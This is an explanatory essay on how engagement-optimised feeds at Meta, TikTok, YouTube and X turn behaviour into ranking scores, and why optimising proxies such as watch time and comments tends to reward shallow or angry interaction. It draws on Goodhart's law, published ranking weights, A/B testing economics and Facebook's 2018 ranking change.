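# How optimising for engagement rewards shallow emotional interaction

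## What engagement-optimised systems are and what counts as shallow

Engagement-optimised systems are programs that choose what to show a person by predicting whether that person will click, keep watching, react, reply or come back. Most large social feeds and short-video apps work this way, and companies have trained some chatbots on related signals of approval. Critics point out that what holds people's attention in the moment overlaps only partly with what they are glad of afterwards, so software built to hold attention may supply a good deal that nobody is glad of.

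### One session

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook chooses which short videos to show a user. The software first gathers clips that might interest the user, some from accounts they follow and some from similar accounts. A lightweight model cuts these down to between ten and a hundred. Other models predict what the user would do with each clip, and the software turns these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring clips first.

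A viewer swipes away a clip of a dance routine after a second, and the software records a skip. She watches all of a clip of a man repairing a clock, and it records a completion and the number of seconds she watched. She likes a clip of a dog. She then watches all of a clip in which a stranger claims that nurses exaggerate how hard they work, and writes a sharp reply, so the software records another completion and a comment. It also records that she shares one clip with her sister and hides another. Moving on to the next clip counts too, because Meta predicts how likely a viewer is to do that after watching a reel.

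Other apps keep similar records. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes models that predict whether someone will watch less than three seconds of a clip, and whether they will watch for longer than 95% of the people who watched clips of the same length. TikTok says it predicts actions such as finishing or skipping a video, following its author and tapping its soundtrack. For X, formerly Twitter, where many posts are text, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists measures including replies, reposts, profile clicks, the time a reader spends on a post, blocks, mutes and reports.

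Much of this behaviour involves hardly any decision. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, swiping on TikTok is so quick that people do not consciously notice it. The paper also puts the average ratio of "hearts" to views at roughly 5%, so most of the recorded behaviour is watching rather than deliberate approval.

Suppose a nurse spends twenty minutes watching videos while she waits for a bus. She watches one about clock repair and one that insults her profession, both to the end, and comments on the second. The two look much alike in the system's log, apart from the comment, and the log doesn't record whether she was glad she spent the time this way.

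### The basic terms

A *recommender system* is the software that selects and orders the clips, and its *ranker* does the ordering. Engineers build or train the ranker to maximise a quantity called its *objective*. On most feeds the objective is some form of *engagement*, which means measurable user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) separates measures of involvement, such as how long someone stays on a page or plays a video, from measures of interaction, such as clicks, likes and skips. A person can spend longer in an app without clicking, liking or skipping any more than before.

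Why engagement, of all things? The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical answer in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company may care about advertising revenue, about contented users, perhaps about civic life. None of these is much help when the software has to choose one post for one person at one moment, because there is no good way to connect a choice that small with its effect months later. Engagement arrives at once, for every post. So it serves as a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the thing one cares about. (Narayanan's own definition of engagement is narrower than the one above. He counts only scores that rest on moment-to-moment actions, which leaves out whether the user returns next week.)

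Using engagement as a proxy for what people want assumes that their behaviour shows what they want. Economists call this *revealed preference*, as opposed to *stated preference*, which is what people say they want when asked. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips before noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. Online behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to posts out of anger and watch videos out of temptation. An explicit like is better evidence than a click that someone values a post, but it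 is hard to say how much better.

Companies do ask users what they want, to some extent. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes combining predictions from behaviour with predictions from survey feedback. Instagram's models also estimate whether a viewer would tap "Interested" if the app offered the choice. But stated preferences have weaknesses too. People answering between two clips give the question little thought, and people with more time to think may name whatever sounds respectable.

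The critics have in mind *reflective value*, which is how much a person, on consideration, is glad to have seen or done something. Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to give reflection priority. They divide the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. One could object that the impulsive self is no less real. That objection seems fair when someone disowns a harmless pleasure out of guilt, but much less fair when someone spends an evening the same way every week and regrets it every time. Reflective value is also difficult to use in practice. Platforms measure engagement constantly, but *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) observes that they rarely measure what users get out of an item.

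### Goodhart's law

An imperfect proxy can still be useful, but problems start when someone optimises for it. This is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and those measures had stopped tracking inflation as they had before. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts this history and traces the popular wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

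Suppose the party host keeps a note of which bowls come back empty. At first, guests leave the stale crackers and finish the good bread, so an empty bowl mostly means good food. Then he begins to plan his parties from the note, buying more of whatever went fastest and trying small variations on it. But food can go fast because it is salty, bite-sized or within reach of the sofa, as well as because it tastes good. Adding salt is quicker and cheaper than cooking better, so after a dozen parties he is serving something very salty, in small pieces, next to the sofa. The bowls are emptier than ever. His note is still accurate, but he can infer less from it about whether anyone enjoyed the food, because he has used it to choose what to serve and his choices have favoured anything that empties a bowl.

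Kleinberg and colleagues note that the comparison becomes strained here, because it requires a host who can engineer chips with incredible precision to maximise how many of them people eat. A platform that selects from an immense stock of content has something close to that power. Machine learning adds to the pressure because training a model, by definition, makes some measure the target.

How bad the result is depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. For any item, let G be its value on the true goal, M its measured value and D the discrepancy between them, so that M = G + D. Choosing the items with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high D. If D has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, the items at the very top may be there almost entirely because of D. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi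 and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that which form applies depends on the tail of D. On a feed, D would have a heavy tail if a few clips were far more gripping than they were worth.

Earlier work of this kind assumed that the discrepancy D and the goal G are independent. That is doubtful for a feed, where what makes a clip hard to leave is often part of what makes it good or bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They show that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both G and D have light tails. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed D in which over-optimisation occurs.

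### Shallow interaction

*Shallow interaction* draws an immediate emotional response, but people place little value on it when they reflect. Both conditions must hold. A clip that nobody reacts to or values is dull rather than shallow, and an engagement ranker will already drop it.

The definition of shallow does not depend on taste or genre. A ten-second joke that a viewer retells at dinner was worth having. Forty minutes of argument about tax policy, in which two strangers restate themselves with growing contempt, may be worth nothing to either of them. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against treating every appeal to impulse as a loss. In their party analogy, the best party still has some chips, and people differ, so nuts are a problem for some guests but not others. Timing matters too, since a viewer may be glad of the first funny clip of an evening but not the sixtieth, even if both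 are equally funny.

Shallowness therefore can't be judged from an item alone, because it describes a person's encounter with that item. A list of a platform's most popular videos is weak evidence of shallowness, however silly the videos look. The same applies to the content a feed displaces. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the expert doesn't match the user's idea of how an expert looks. The same user lingers over an angry video, enjoying it in the moment but regretting it later. A ranker based on what users watch would count this behaviour in favour of showing more angry videos and less medical advice.

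A behavioural log also fails to separate pleasant responses from unpleasant ones. Anger and anxiety can hold a person's attention as firmly as amusement, approval or flattery, and they too can lengthen a visit or draw a comment. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* uses the word "rubbernecking", after drivers who slow down to look at a crash, for the way people pause over trashy posts that they would never share. Disgust can also draw clicks, as with the online advertisements featuring earwax or toenail fungus that Narayanan discusses. So few people click on any advertisement that the software counts a revolting one as a success if even one person in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity. The people who recoil and leave the page at once do not count against the advertisement.

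Only the pleasant responses are satisfying in the ordinary sense. In a feed's defence, one can reasonably say "it gives people what they enjoy" about the dog clip, but that describes the nurse's reply to the stranger poorly. A company that asked users "did you like this?" straight after a post would probably detect much of the anxiety but little of the flattery, because flattery is pleasant at the time and seems thin only later. The line is sometimes blurred, since people can enjoy indignation, as Narayanan's imagined viewer does.

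### The loop

One session matters little. The effects build up through repetition, in a cycle with five steps:

1. A company picks a measure, such as watch time or comments, often because time in the app brings in advertising revenue.
2. A ranker predicts that measure for each user and each item, and puts the items with the highest predictions first.
3. Users respond or fail to respond, and the software records which.
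4. Users and suppliers of content learn from the responses. Someone who posts finds out which posts bring likes; a video maker sees which opening kept viewers from leaving.
5. Engineers retrain the system on the new records, which describe behaviour that the earlier rankings helped to produce.

This is a *reward loop*, in which a response brings a reward, so people and software supply more of whatever caused the response, and it recurs. The stranger who complained about nurses got a burst of comments. If the measure gives weight to comments, the ranker shows his clip to more people who resemble the nurse, and some of them write sharp replies too. He then makes another, slightly harsher clip. The clock repairer held his viewers' attention equally well but gave them nothing to argue with, so he gets a smaller audience and perhaps an idea of what to change. Small differences can compound. Narayanan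 suggests that a post 10% more engaging than another by the same creator might get a hundred times the reach.

These systems can encourage shallow interaction without anyone intending it. The nurse wanted to pass the time, the video makers wanted an audience, and the engineers wanted accurate predictions. Narayanan stresses that ranking software mostly finds patterns in past behaviour and involves little human judgement about what makes a good recommendation. He attributes many of the familiar faults of social media to the way people and software influence each other. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a platform designed solely to improve its users' welfare can make them worse off, because it infers their welfare from their behaviour. TikTok acknowledges an "engagement bias that can affect any recommendation system" and says it is working on protections against it.

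Part of the loop is deliberate. Narayanan says the industry's reliance on automatic, unreflective choices is entirely intentional. The industry calls this "frictionless design", and he says companies treat a user who stops to exercise judgement as a problem to solve.

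## Why companies build for time and attention

Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention grows scarcer as information grows more plentiful. Herbert Simon made this point in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), where he compared it to a growing population of rabbits running short of lettuce. He was thinking mainly of organisations, and argued that a new information system helps an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out, so that people have less to read.

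A feed partly fits that description, since it cuts millions of posts down to the few hundred that one person might see in a day. But its owner makes money by selling some of the attention it gathers, so the owner has a reason to gather more. The supply of things to look at is also growing, while the number of hours in a day is fixed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that its image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the posts of friends and creators.

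### What an extra minute earns

The revenue of an advertising business is the product of four quantities:

revenue = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

A hypothetical video app has 100 million daily users, who each spend half an hour a day on it. It shows 40 adverts an hour and earns half a cent from each. That makes 50 million hours of use, two billion adverts and $10 million a day. If a redesign keeps each user for another 18 seconds a day, time spent and revenue both rise by 1%. The company earns an extra $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, with few extra costs.

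Meta reports most of these quantities, or changes in them, every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, it showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier, and the average price rose by 14% (Meta, 2026). Together, these increases imply growth of about 25%, close to the 26% rise in total revenue, to $64.6 billion. The number of people using at least one of Meta's apps each day grew by only 3%, to 3.64 billion. Each daily user therefore saw roughly 7% more adverts, either because they spent longer on the apps or because adverts appeared more often. More than four in ten of the world's people already use its apps, so Meta can't expect much of its future growth to come from new users.

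Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter. If people spent 1% more time on its apps, and adverts per hour and their price held steady, Meta would earn about $590 million more a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. The extra time would probably earn less than the average. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that growth in the number of adverts, especially in places where they earn little, had held down the average price. But even at half the average rate, the extra time would bring in more than $1 billion a year.

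A company could instead show more adverts per hour, but then people listen or watch less. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) divided almost 35 million users of the music service Pandora into groups that heard different numbers of adverts for 21 months. The groups with more adverts listened for fewer hours, and more of their members stopped listening altogether. The full effect was three times what the researchers would have found in a month-long trial.

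### Why engagement wins inside a company

Many people who work on feeds care about users. They still tend to lose arguments over whether to prioritise engagement, largely because engagement is much easier to measure than users' wellbeing.

Suppose an engineer at Instagram proposes a change to the ranker. Her team runs an *A/B test*, in which software randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the team compares how the two groups behave. The effects are usually tiny. Li described one release as the company's largest single ranking improvement on Reels to date, and it raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 0.15%.

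The team needs a very large sample to detect so small a change. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people in each group at 16 × (s/d)², where d is the difference the team hopes to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If s is about as large as the average number of sessions, detecting a difference of 0.15% requires 16/0.0015², or about seven million people in each group. Instagram has two billion daily users and already logs what they all do, so the team can have an answer within days or weeks.

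Now suppose the engineer wants to know whether people are happier with their visits. She plans to ask whether their last visit was worth the time, and half usually say yes. To detect a 0.15% relative rise in that share, she needs the same seven million answers in each group. If one person in fifty replies, she must interrupt about 350 million people for each version of the ranker. A smaller survey would interrupt fewer people, but it could detect only much larger effects. A change may also take weeks to cause regret or years to wear away trust. By then the company will have released hundreds of other changes, and it will struggle to tell which one was responsible.

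Short tests can even reward a company for making its product worse. Kohavi and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more adverts as they did. Microsoft's researchers recognised the bug and recommended measuring how often people came back instead. They could recognise it because people agree on what a bad search result looks like. A team that sees people watching more of a video feed has no such obvious reason to be suspicious.

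Targets add to the pressure. In 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as the investor John Doerr recounts admiringly in *Measure What Matters* (2018). Internal documents shown at trial have since made other companies' targets public. When a team's success depends on such a number, an engineer who suspects that a feature leaves people worse off has to argue from intuition against a colleague who can show that it raises the number.

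### How small wins add up

A/B testing works as a selection process. Staff propose many variations, release the ones that raise the chosen measure, drop the rest and start the next round from the versions they released.

A team might spend a few years making small changes to an app. It shortens the pause before the next clip, makes the notification badge red, moves the clock off the screen and sends a reminder in the early evening. Each change has a respectable reason and adds 0.1% to the time people spend in the app. After a hundred such changes, people spend 10.5% more time there, so someone who used to spend an hour a day now spends about 66 minutes. Nobody proposed taking another six minutes a day from every user, and the staff might well have refused if somebody had.

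The economist Alfred Kahn described this pattern in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Travellers to and from Ithaca, New York, chose to drive or fly one trip at a time until the passenger railway closed, though no one had asked whether they wanted to lose it.

Gains in the time people spend can accumulate quickly. MarketBeat reported that Meta's ranking changes raised time spent on Instagram Reels by 10% in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, total time on Instagram was up by a double-digit percentage from a year earlier, and Li credited most of the rise to better recommendations.

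None of this proves that the product got worse. If changes that lengthen visits are equally likely to make them more or less worthwhile, the effects should roughly cancel out over a hundred releases. If the changes are even slightly more likely to make visits less worthwhile, Goodhart's law applies and the losses accumulate. Companies can guard against this by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a year or more, then asking those users and everyone else how they feel. This is slow and delays improvements for the small group.

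### Features that lengthen a visit

Some of the best-known results of this process change the moments when a person decides whether to continue, and have little to do with ranking.

*Infinite scroll* loads more posts before the user reaches the end of the page. Readers no longer have to click "next", which used to give them a natural place to stop. Public trials of the feature by itself are few and small. Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, compared it with a version in which people had to react to each post before they could see another. Their 30 participants remembered more of what they had read in the second version, but most found that version frustrating. The trial therefore provides more evidence about inattentive reading than about time spent, and reacting to every post takes more effort than turning a page.

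*Autoplay* starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, whereas viewers previously had to choose to continue. Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues recruited 76 Netflix users for *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025) and had some of them switch autoplay off. Those people watched less per day and in shorter sessions. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having, and some liked the convenience.

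Notifications prompt people who are doing something else to decide whether to return to an app. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, assigned 237 people to different delivery schedules for two weeks. Those who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. People who received none became more anxious about what they were missing. Interruptions evidently do some harm, but some of them bring news that people want.

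A *streak* counts the days in a row on which someone has used an app. On Snapchat, two friends share a streak, and both must send something every day to keep it going. The longer it lasts, the more they stand to lose by skipping a day. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) reports experiments in which people were more likely to carry on with an activity when a log showed their streak intact than when it showed it broken, even if they had done the same amount. This can help someone learning Spanish, but on a messaging app it can also lead people to send a meaningless photo just to keep the streak going.

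Visible like counts give people who post a reason to return and check, and they show everyone else what is popular. Instagram began hiding the counts from some users in 2019. In 2021 it said the change had pleased some people and annoyed others, and it made hiding the counts optional. It did not publish detailed results on how the change affected time spent in the app.

The trials indicate that autoplay lengthens viewing, at least among the Netflix users studied, and that the other features affect memory, mood or persistence in ways that could plausibly lengthen use. Companies have far better evidence from testing these features on millions of people, but they have published little of it.

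### Would unhappy users leave?

Companies answer that it is in their interest to look after their users, because people who are bored or angry eventually go elsewhere. They therefore see long-term use as a fair sign of satisfaction. Li told investors that time spent and resharing are "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". She also pointed to new controls, such as a page where Instagram users can describe in their own words what they want to see.

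There is evidence for this view. In early 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day by showing fewer viral videos. *Focusing on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that Google halved the number of adverts on mobile searches because its researchers had found that people who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. Meta's analysts wrote in *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022) that sending fewer notifications reduced visits to Facebook at first but increased them in the longer run.

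In all these cases someone at the company accepted a short-term loss, and researchers at Google and Facebook had measured effects that an ordinary test would have missed. Pandora's listeners left so gradually that a month's data would not have shown most of the damage. Anger is harder to detect than boredom, because an angry person may stay all evening to argue and give up the app only a year later.

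The argument also assumes that people who would be better off without a product can stop using it. This is doubtful when all their friends use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than a thousand American college students, with real money at stake. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the students to imagine that others at their college would deactivate too, and to value a shutdown that included everyone.

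On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while others stayed, which by the usual standard means both apps were worth having. The same users would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. By this second measure, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would have been better off if the app did not exist.

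The two sets of figures are consistent because using an app is different from living among people who use it. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off in a world with it. Quitting while others stayed would cost that user another $59, leaving them $87 worse off. The average student is therefore better off using the app, but would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 and again concluded that total welfare was negative once they counted the effects on non-users.

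There are good reasons to be cautious about such valuations. A month without TikTok is a poor guide to a world in which it never existed, because people can put up with a short absence or catch up afterwards. Students' friends are unusually concentrated on a few apps, so the pressure to join may be weaker among middle-aged workers, for example. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the difference between $59 and $28 hard to interpret. Someone who imagines a campus without TikTok may picture friends talking over lunch, but many of them would probably open another video app.

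Some of these problems could exaggerate the trap, and others could understate it. Experiments on self-control suggest that habit may raise the payment people ask for to leave while others stay. The exact dollar figures deserve little weight. The change of sign is more convincing because it came from the same people answering about the same app, and it undermines the claim that users who stay must be satisfied. It does not show that ranking or autoplay caused the trap, since a chronological feed that everyone's friends used could have the same effect.

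### Is advertising the cause?

Critics often blame advertising for companies' focus on time and attention. If they are right, companies that charge users directly should have little reason to care how long people use their products.

Netflix carried no adverts until late 2022, but it had already been playing the next episode automatically for about ten years. Two of its executives explained the reasoning in *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). Netflix earned money only while members kept paying, so it wanted to know which changes persuaded them to stay. Cancellations are rare and slow to appear in a test, but members who watched more were also more likely to stay, so Netflix used hours of viewing as a proxy for retention. Duolingo, a language-learning app that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions, relies heavily on streaks for similar reasons.

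The two kinds of business differ in what they gain from heavy users. The imaginary video app earns 20 cents from every hour, whether it is a user's first of the month or eightieth. A subscription service gains a lot when a member goes from one hour a month to ten, because that member may otherwise cancel. It gains almost nothing when someone goes from sixty hours to eighty, and it has to pay for the extra streaming. Some subscription businesses, such as gyms, even profit from customers who stay away.

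Advertising thus strengthens the incentive to lengthen use, especially among heavy users, but the incentive exists without it. A proper test would randomly assign users to versions of the same product funded by advertising or by subscriptions, but companies have published no such test. The nearest everyday comparison is a subscription that removes the adverts from an existing app, which usually leaves the rest of the design unchanged. YouTube Premium subscribers, for example, see no adverts, but YouTube divides part of their fees among video makers according to how long subscribers watch each one, so video makers still earn more by keeping them watching.

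## How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

The software that orders a feed has to give each post a score, whatever the company wants the feed to achieve. X now publishes much of its code, which shows in unusual detail where that score comes from. Other large feeds work in broadly the same way, though their parts have different names.

### From millions of posts to one score

The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes two sources of posts, a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows and a search of the rest of the platform. A neural network converts the user's history into a long list of numbers and each post into another of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means people with similar histories have tended to respond to similar posts. The software keeps the posts with the highest totals,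 then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

A larger model called Phoenix, which X adapted from its Grok language model, estimates which of fifteen actions the user would take on each remaining post, from liking it to reporting it. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the model learns what is relevant to people entirely from their past behaviour.

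The ranker combines these estimates into a score:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The Σ means that the software multiplies each action's weight by its probability and adds up the results. It sorts the posts by score, shows the highest and records what the user does. Engineers then train the next version of the model on those records. A TikTok document that Ben Smith of the *New York Times* obtained in 2021 contains a formula of the same form, which multiplies predicted likes, comments, plays and viewing time by separate weights.

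Suppose two posts could go at the top of the nurse's feed: a pharmacist's explanation of which tablets people should never cut in half, and the stranger's complaint about nurses. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the weights are the ones Facebook gave to a like, an emoji reaction and a substantial comment in 2018.

| Action | Weight | Pharmacist: probability | Pharmacist: points | Stranger: probability | Stranger: points |
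|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Score | | | 0.30 | | 0.83 |

If every action had the same weight, the pharmacist would rank higher, with 11.5 expected responses per hundred viewings against the stranger's 9. With Facebook's weights, the stranger scores nearly three times as much as the pharmacist, and most of the stranger's score comes from a 2% chance of a comment.

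A penalty can reverse the order. If the nurse has a 1% chance of hiding the stranger's post and a 0.05% chance of hiding the pharmacist's, and hiding has a weight of −60, the stranger's post scores 0.23 and the pharmacist's 0.27. The company decides which post she sees first when it chooses the weights, even though no employee has looked at either.

Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent and lets the software reuse them, but it also means that a furious post gets the same score whether or not the posts around it are furious too. X makes some adjustments afterwards, such as lowering the scores of further posts from the same author.

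### From EdgeRank to watch time

Facebook described an early ranking formula, EdgeRank, to software developers in 2010. For each interaction on a post, it multiplied three numbers: how close the viewer was to the person involved, a weight for the type of interaction, and a factor that shrank as the interaction aged. It then added the products together. A close friend's comment from an hour ago could count for much more than an acquaintance's like from yesterday. EdgeRank used past interactions, while its successors predict what each viewer will do next. By 2013 Facebook was using machine learning with more than 100,000 factors.

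YouTube at first favoured videos that people were likely to click on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted even if the viewer left annoyed after five seconds. In 2012 YouTube switched to favouring *watch time*, the number of minutes people spent watching. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change.

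*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, explains how they made a model that would normally predict clicks predict minutes watched instead. They trained it on records of videos appearing on people's screens. Each appearance without a click counted once, while each click counted in proportion to how long the person then watched.

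Suppose a thumbnail appears 100 times, and five people click on it and watch for four minutes each. The model learns a ratio of 20 minutes watched to 95 ignored appearances, or 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.2 minutes per appearance. A more lurid thumbnail also appears 100 times and attracts 20 clicks, but those viewers leave after 30 seconds. Its ratio is 10 minutes to 80 ignored appearances, or about 0.13, so it scores lower on watch time despite getting four times as many clicks.

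Ranking by watch time therefore penalises videos that disappoint people quickly, but does little about those that disappoint them after twenty minutes. It also favours long videos over short ones that answer the viewer's question. YouTube has since added other signals, including predictions of how viewers would answer satisfaction surveys.

### The weights at Twitter and X

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites an analysis of the weights given to each action by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. By his reading, a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Twitter soon halved the weight for replies. According to its notes, engineers had originally set the weights so that each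 action contributed about equally to the average score, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's overall metrics.

The company, which Musk renamed X, released its Grok-based ranker in January 2026 but did not publish the working weights until 13 August. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the weights, and The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives the same positive values. A dash in this table marks an action missing from the published lists.

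| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27, then 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023 also mutes and blocks) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

After the August release, some people concluded that one report would cancel out 468 likes. X corrected them in a note the next day. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, and reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. The large weight on reports mainly keeps them from having a negligible effect on the score. If a typical viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, that chance adds 0.01 to the post's score, while a report that is a thousand times less likely subtracts about 0.005.

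The table suggests that X now gives less weight to arguments. A reply counted as much as 54 likes when Twitter first published its weights and as much as 10 in August 2026, although the comparison is loose because a different model now supplies the probabilities. The action with the highest weight is copying a link, which people often do to send a post to someone they know. The Space Lab argues that the penalties also make "ragebait" a poor way to gain reach. That should hold for posts that people mute or report, but the nurse who writes a sharp reply to the stranger does neither, and her reply raises the predicted engagement for his next post.

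X has continued to change the ranker. In October 2026 Musk announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that looks for posts people will read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence these models have, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*.

Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of a chatbot, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a still later version labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description, predicted replies to such posts do not count. He could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code. He also reports that the penalty for "not interested" has grown to −55.72. But the weight of a like has risen to 0.708, so the penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August.

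Published weights don't show which posts a neural network predicts people will answer. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann called a Grok-based release less transparent than one might assume. The August release partly answers this criticism, because X says that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before publication, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube describe many of the signals they use but do not publish their current weights.

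### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's January 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case of a company choosing new weights to benefit its users and getting results it did not want. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts from businesses and media were crowding out posts from friends and family. Research suggested that talking with people one cares about was good for wellbeing, while passively reading or watching might not be. Facebook would therefore favour posts that started conversations. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it.

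The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff worried that people who stopped interacting might eventually stop visiting, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz examined for the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021).

The new measure gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post*'s *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021) that Facebook had already been valuing every emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five likes since 2017.

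Staff had warned at the time that favouring controversial posts might encourage spam and abuse. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Other internal memos reported that such material was also unusually common among reshared posts. The angry face was the least used reaction, but it was concentrated on certain posts, which benefited from its weight in the ranking.

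Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 about a BuzzFeed article called "21 Things That Almost All White People Are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

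Political parties in Europe gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Several parties, including some that had become much more negative themselves, worried about the effect on democracy.

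These complaints are weak evidence of how much the ranking change contributed. Parties have other reasons to campaign negatively, and blaming an algorithm is convenient for them. Facebook's later revisions provide better evidence. In 2018 the company cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes, and in September 2020 it cut the angry face to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes. According to the *Post*, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. So at least by then, the earlier weighting was causing harm without measurably increasing engagement.

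Other revisions met more resistance. Part of the ranker boosted posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed removing this boost, and by 2020 Facebook had done so for political and health content. According to an employee's account of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg would not extend the change more widely if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. In 2021 Facebook began showing less political content overall. In January 2025 it said it would go back to ranking political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views.

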